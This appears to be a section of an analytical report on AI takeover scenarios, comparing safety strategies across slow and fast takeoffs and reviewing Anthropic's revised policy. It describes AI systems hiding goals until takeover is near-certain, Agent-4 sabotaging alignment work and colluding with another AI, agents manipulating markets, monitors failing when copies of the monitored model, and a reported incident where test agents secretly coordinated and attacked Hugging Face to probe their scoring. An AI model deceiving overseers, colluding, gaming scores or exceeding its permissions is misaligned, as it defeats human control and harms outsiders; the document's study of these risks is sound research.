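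The thresholds were also less clear than the company had hoped. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and more powerful models tend to arrive before such trials finish. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and some of the safeguards it had in mind were too difficult for one company. The research organisation RAND calls the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

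Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Deciding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, so there was enormous pressure to decide that it hadn't. He felt that pressure, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. He also expects that if Anthropic paused alone today, it would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

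These reasons weaken the part of the 2023 portfolio meant for pessimistic scenarios. Anthropic was supposed to collect convincing evidence and raise the alarm, but Karnofsky expects a long period in which it can neither show that its models are safe nor convince most people that they are dangerous. The new policy doesn't oblige the company to stop when it is in doubt, although in 2023 Anthropic treated doubt as a reason to assume that the worst might be true.

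A pause by one company is worthwhile only if it has a good enough chance of persuading others. Suppose it would cut the risk by 15 points if governments responded, and raise it by two points if they didn't, because a careful developer had fallen behind. The pause would then reduce the expected risk if the chance of a response was above 2/17, or about 12%. Karnofsky thinks a pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he objects to a company promising to pause as soon as it believes its models are dangerous, since others probably won't believe it yet.

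### What the critics object to

thezvi thinks it was right to admit that the company wasn't going to keep the promise, but he still holds Anthropic responsible for breaking it. People had relied on the promise, and he argues that breaking it will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. If so, the company's way of hedging has damaged the international and industry agreements that would be most necessary in a pessimistic scenario.

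He quotes Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of Anthropic, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to drop it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepts that he and others made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and calls this poor judgement.

The new policy also goes further than the old escape clause. thezvi points out that the clause applied when a rival was about to pass a threshold, whereas Anthropic is now willing to pass one first. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR liked the greater transparency but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and, without fixed thresholds, never sets off an alarm.

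Other critics dispute that Anthropic has to accept the political climate. One reader whom thezvi quotes argued that its leaders could help change that climate by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. Williams and Freund argue that if only regulation can solve the problem of competition, then by its own logic Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They prefer an open admission because they think that leaving the promise in place and then using the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They value the risk reports, though Anthropic still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing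 anything similar.

Karnofsky doesn't believe any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. OpenAI's pauses later in 2026 are only weak evidence against his view, because they followed incidents rather than a model crossing a threshold set in a policy.

### The promises that remain

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. First, if it has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a similar argument, it will delay if necessary to match their safety.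 In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can also pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise to match the others. If each of five competitors has an independent 80% chance of providing the evidence, the chance that all of them do is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Karnofsky expects these promises to do little good or harm as they stand, partly because companies know little about one another's safeguards. Audits required by law could supply some of that information, and the promise to match competitors would then apply more often.

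## Which strategies work in mixed scenarios

A portfolio spreads effort over several scenarios, but people mostly judge single strategies against the two standard packages. Writers on AI risk have also described scenarios that mix the two, and four of these are enough to test which strategies still work when only part of a package comes true. The AI Futures Project similarly tests its own policies by writing out in detail how they would work in practice. According to Lawfare, it calls this "scenario scrutiny".

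### Slow progress with one winner

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff. He assumed that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times as fast, and put the chance of such an advantage at 30% or more.

His evidence came from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead at the old pace, and AI companies could plausibly be that far ahead of their rivals.

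In Kokotajlo's story, the leading AI companies "go quiet". They use what everyone else publishes but keep their own discoveries secret, so the leader has more ideas to work with than anyone else, even though the rest of the world discovers more in total. Spies and leaks reduce its lead but don't eliminate it. Kokotajlo mainly feared that a misaligned AI inside the leading project would then take over.

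In early 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the main argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project is 36 ideas ahead of a rival that gains one idea a month, so the rival is 36 months behind. Research then speeds up everywhere, so that both projects can use nine new published ideas a month, and the leader finds one more each month that it keeps secret. After a year the leader is 48 ideas ahead, but the rival needs only a little over five months to reach the leader's current position. At the old pace, 48 ideas would take four years, far less than the 30 years Kokotajlo had in mind.

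Christiano also objected that a secretive project still needs chips, energy and data from the rest of the economy. Projects that trade their innovations for these would grow faster than projects that keep everything to themselves.

The scenario is still possible if one project does a large share of the world's research. Kokotajlo guessed that 30% of the strategically relevant progress would probably be enough at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, though he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight its government, because it might use AI to gain control of the government through lobbying and activism.

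In a slow takeoff, a single winner probably needs a huge concentration of researchers and chips, which takes years to build and is hard to hide. Governments have time to prevent this concentration by limiting mergers or requiring companies to publish their methods. But the leading company can use that time to influence the government.

### Slow progress with hidden goals

In part 2 of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, as in the brain-in-a-box story, AI systems that seek influence perform well in training to gain it. Christiano thinks such systems could be common, because influence is useful for many different goals. If developers then favour systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence.

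These systems are useful for years, though a few may fail alarmingly, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. Eventually society depends on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off a chain of failures, and the systems stop cooperating because they have more to gain from the chaos than from cooperating. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and it isn't carried out.

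One commenter doubted that AI systems would all try to seize power at once, since those with the most influence also have the most to lose. The commenter compared them to the world's leaders, who could all launch coups at once but don't. Another commenter replied that something similar happened in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without much coordination.

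Yudkowsky described a more patient AI in a 2021 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and funder of AI safety research. An early system might plot openly because it hasn't yet realised that its developers will react. Yudkowsky thought such a stage was more likely than not. A more capable system would hide its plans and wait while its chance of success rose from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9999%. It would act only when the small gain in certainty was no longer worth further delay. A system that expected its developers to replace it might act sooner, which would give people some warning.

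It is dangerous when an AI stops plotting openly, because it may have learned to hide its plans. Yudkowsky expects developers to congratulate themselves on their latest fix when this happens.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, from April 2025, describes a scenario with both gradual progress and deception. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each AI model to help build the next. One of these models, Agent-4, does most of the research, and people can barely follow its work. Researchers notice that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage those tasks. A committee then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with China only months behind.

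If the committee continues, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to Agent-4. This successor makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart, and the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. If the committee slows down, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with models whose reasoning people can read, but a small group ends up with enormous power. Progress is gradual because each model grows out of the last, but most of it happens within a single year, so the story is close to a fast takeoff. Unlike Christiano's scenario, it also has one clear leader for most of that year.

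### A fast jump shared by several systems

Critch's "Flash Economy", in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, begins when a company publishes free software that can negotiate deals. Developers use it to set up automated organisations that look for profitable agreements and take a cut. There are five after a month and dozens after two. Better bargaining methods would earn these organisations more, so they soon acquire computing power and start doing their own AI research.

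By day 90, many can predict how companies and stock markets will react. Some set up anonymous news sites and publish true but carefully chosen information that makes companies more willing to deal with them. By the end of the first year, robots are building 100,000 free houses a day, and homeowners who might object to falling prices receive cars and yachts. Governments respond slowly because, unlike a pandemic, the change looks like good news.

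In the second year, three of the organisations start building factories that build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more a day. If none of them ran out of materials, one factory would become

$$6^{10} \approx 60\ \text{million}$$

after ten days. To avoid a war, the three organisations divide the Earth and the space above it between them. The ending is the same as in the slower Production Web.

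The story has several winners only because the software is public from the first day. If the company had kept it secret, a lead of a few weeks might have been enough for the company or its AI to dominate. In a fast takeoff, good information security therefore makes a single winner more likely than publishing does. Neither approach is safe by itself, so a government would have to decide before the takeoff whether it was better prepared for one winner or several.

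### A fast jump with an open proxy

The last mixture is close to the story many people remember from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A company trains an AI to maximise production, and within weeks the AI becomes far more capable than people. It knows that its makers wanted something else, but that doesn't change what it does. It takes over power stations, mines and farmland for its factories, and nobody can stop it.

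An AI with this goal would usually have a good reason to hide it. It might be open about the goal if it became unstoppable before it learned to predict how people would react, or if it improved so quickly that it never needed their trust.

Openness would help mainly before the jump, because weaker systems might show the same flaw. In a well-known early example, an AI trained on the score of a boat-racing game went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Clarke and Martin also suggest that people might be able to bargain with an AI whose goal they understand, by threatening the thing it wants. People would have to do this early, while they could still carry out the threat.

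### Seven strategies in four scenarios

The verdicts below assume that people carry out each strategy competently and start before the scenario begins. For example, the theorists finish their theory, and governments sign the halt and enforce it. "Works" means the strategy would then probably prevent a takeover. "In part" means it would lower the risk but leave an obvious gap. In the first scenario, the winner's AI has flaws that people can see.

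| Strategy | Slow, one winner | Slow, hidden goals | Fast, several systems | Fast, open proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Works | In part: every developer has to use it | Fails: anyone can run an unsafe system | Works |
| Pivotal act | In part: rivals have time to react | Fails: the AI that performs it may be deceptive | Fails: nobody is far enough ahead | In part: a careful project has to be first |
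| Iterative alignment | Works | In part: it catches only systems too weak to hide | Fails: there is no time for repairs | In part: weaker systems have to show the flaw |
| Institutional reform | In part: the winner may outgrow the state | In part: AI can hide the evidence | In part: only existing rules help | Fails: the AI needs nobody's permission |
| National project | In part: power is still concentrated | Fails: racing empowers a deceptive AI | Fails: shared technology leaves no lead | In part: the lead has to go to repairs |
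| International halt | Works | Works | In part: cheap software escapes chip limits | Works |
| Plans graded by lead time | Works | In part: extra time needs better tests | Fails: there is no lead to use | In part: developers have to stop before the jump |

The halt does best largely because it is judged as if governments had already agreed to it, and that agreement is its most doubtful part. Agent foundations research has a similar advantage, because it is judged as if the theory were finished, which it may never be. Iterative alignment needs less luck to get started, because companies already do it, but the verdict on it changes as soon as the AI can hide its goals.

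### Slow progress and invisible failures

How much slow progress helps iterative alignment depends on how many failures people can see. Let $v$ be the chance that one generation of AI fails clearly enough to make people change course, and let $n$ be the number of generations before AI is able to take over. The chance of at least one such warning is

$$1 - (1 - v)^n$$

If $v$ is 20%, five generations give a 67% chance of a warning. If AI hides most of its failures and $v$ is only 2%, five generations give a 10% chance and ten give 18%. A single generation that is open about its flaws, with $v$ at 50%, is more likely to give a warning than ten that hide them. A fast takeoff with an open proxy could therefore be easier to prepare for than a slow one with deception, provided that the open failures come before the jump.

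People disagree about how visible deception would be. In one online discussion, a commenter distinguished an AI's ability to take over the world from its ability to deceive people and to judge whether a takeover would succeed. If deception and good judgement develop first, the AI could hide its intentions until it is strong enough to win, so its first attempt will probably succeed even if every ability grows smoothly.

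Another commenter answered that AI systems would probably deceive people about smaller things first, as people do to each other. This commenter gave rough odds of 90% for deception comparable to a crime, 60% for deception causing damage that would be huge news, and 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world. These odds assumed smooth progress and that nobody had solved the problem by the time AI could do that much damage.

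Smaller failures may not change policy, though. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that COVID-19 had killed 600,000 Americans and that American institutions had changed very little in response. If only a failed takeover would persuade governments, there is an 80% chance they won't get a sufficient warning, even by the optimistic commenter's estimate.

### Many systems that act as one

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that it matters how similar AI systems are, as well as how many there are. Training a leading model costs far more than copying it, so many users may run the same one. He expects competitors who train their own to imitate the leader's methods, including its safety methods, because that is the cautious choice. A commenter compared this to fighter planes, almost all of which were biplanes in the First World War and metal monoplanes in the Second, whichever side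 built them.

If Hubinger is right, advanced AI systems will be nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned. Misaligned systems with similar goals could wait for the same moment and act together, so a world with thousands of AI systems might behave like a world with one. A fast takeoff by many deceptive copies would then closely resemble the original fast package.

Critics think Hubinger exaggerates how similar AI systems would be to one another. Companies adapt a model to different jobs by training it further, which could change its goals as well as its skills. People are also very similar to one another and still fight, partly because each wants things for themselves, and identical AI systems might do the same. Hubinger replies that once a system is general enough, further training mostly teaches it which task to do and leaves its underlying goals unchanged.

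Similarity between AI systems makes it less likely that any of them is misaligned, but more likely that all of them are. Suppose ten companies each have a 10% chance of building a misaligned AI. If these chances are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one company does, but its AI will probably face several aligned systems. If all ten use the same methods and succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 10%, but if they fail, no aligned systems are left to help.

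The same is true when one AI checks another. If a system and its monitor each have a 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance that both are misaligned is 1% if the risks are independent and 10% if the two are copies. A regulator that uses AI to audit companies should therefore avoid the companies' own models and models closely related to them.

Similarity between AI systems helps iterative alignment as long as the flaws are visible, because a fix for one system works for the others. If the flaws are hidden, similarity mostly spreads the danger. The publication rules in *AI 2040* would protect people against a single dominant company, but they might also lead every company to train the same hidden flaw into its AI.

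### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scoring them.

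The incident doesn't fit either package. It happened during gradual progress, with no sudden jump to superintelligence, but the agents coordinated without permission and attacked outsiders, which people usually associate with a hostile AI. Their apparent interest in the scoring looks more like proxy failure. The agents also behaved partly like a single actor. The 700 that joined in were enough to cause the incident, but about 500 didn't, which suggests that agents from one developer don't automatically act together.

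One incident can't establish how often agents would behave like this. These agents were taking a test of cyberattacks, so breaking into computers was close to what their developers had asked for, and agents doing ordinary office work might never try it. The incident also doesn't show whether any of them had goals that would last beyond the test. They all came from one company, so the incident provides no evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate. Because people discovered this attack, it isn't evidence of how many others they have missed.

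The attack on Hugging Face does show that a developer may not be the first to notice when its agents attack someone. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Four days is a short delay in a slow takeoff, but in the Flash Economy the number of factories could grow more than a thousandfold in that time. Rules requiring victims to report attacks quickly would help whether the agents were deceptive or just chasing a score. Measures that limit what AI systems can do have the same advantage, since they don't depend on knowing the systems' goals.
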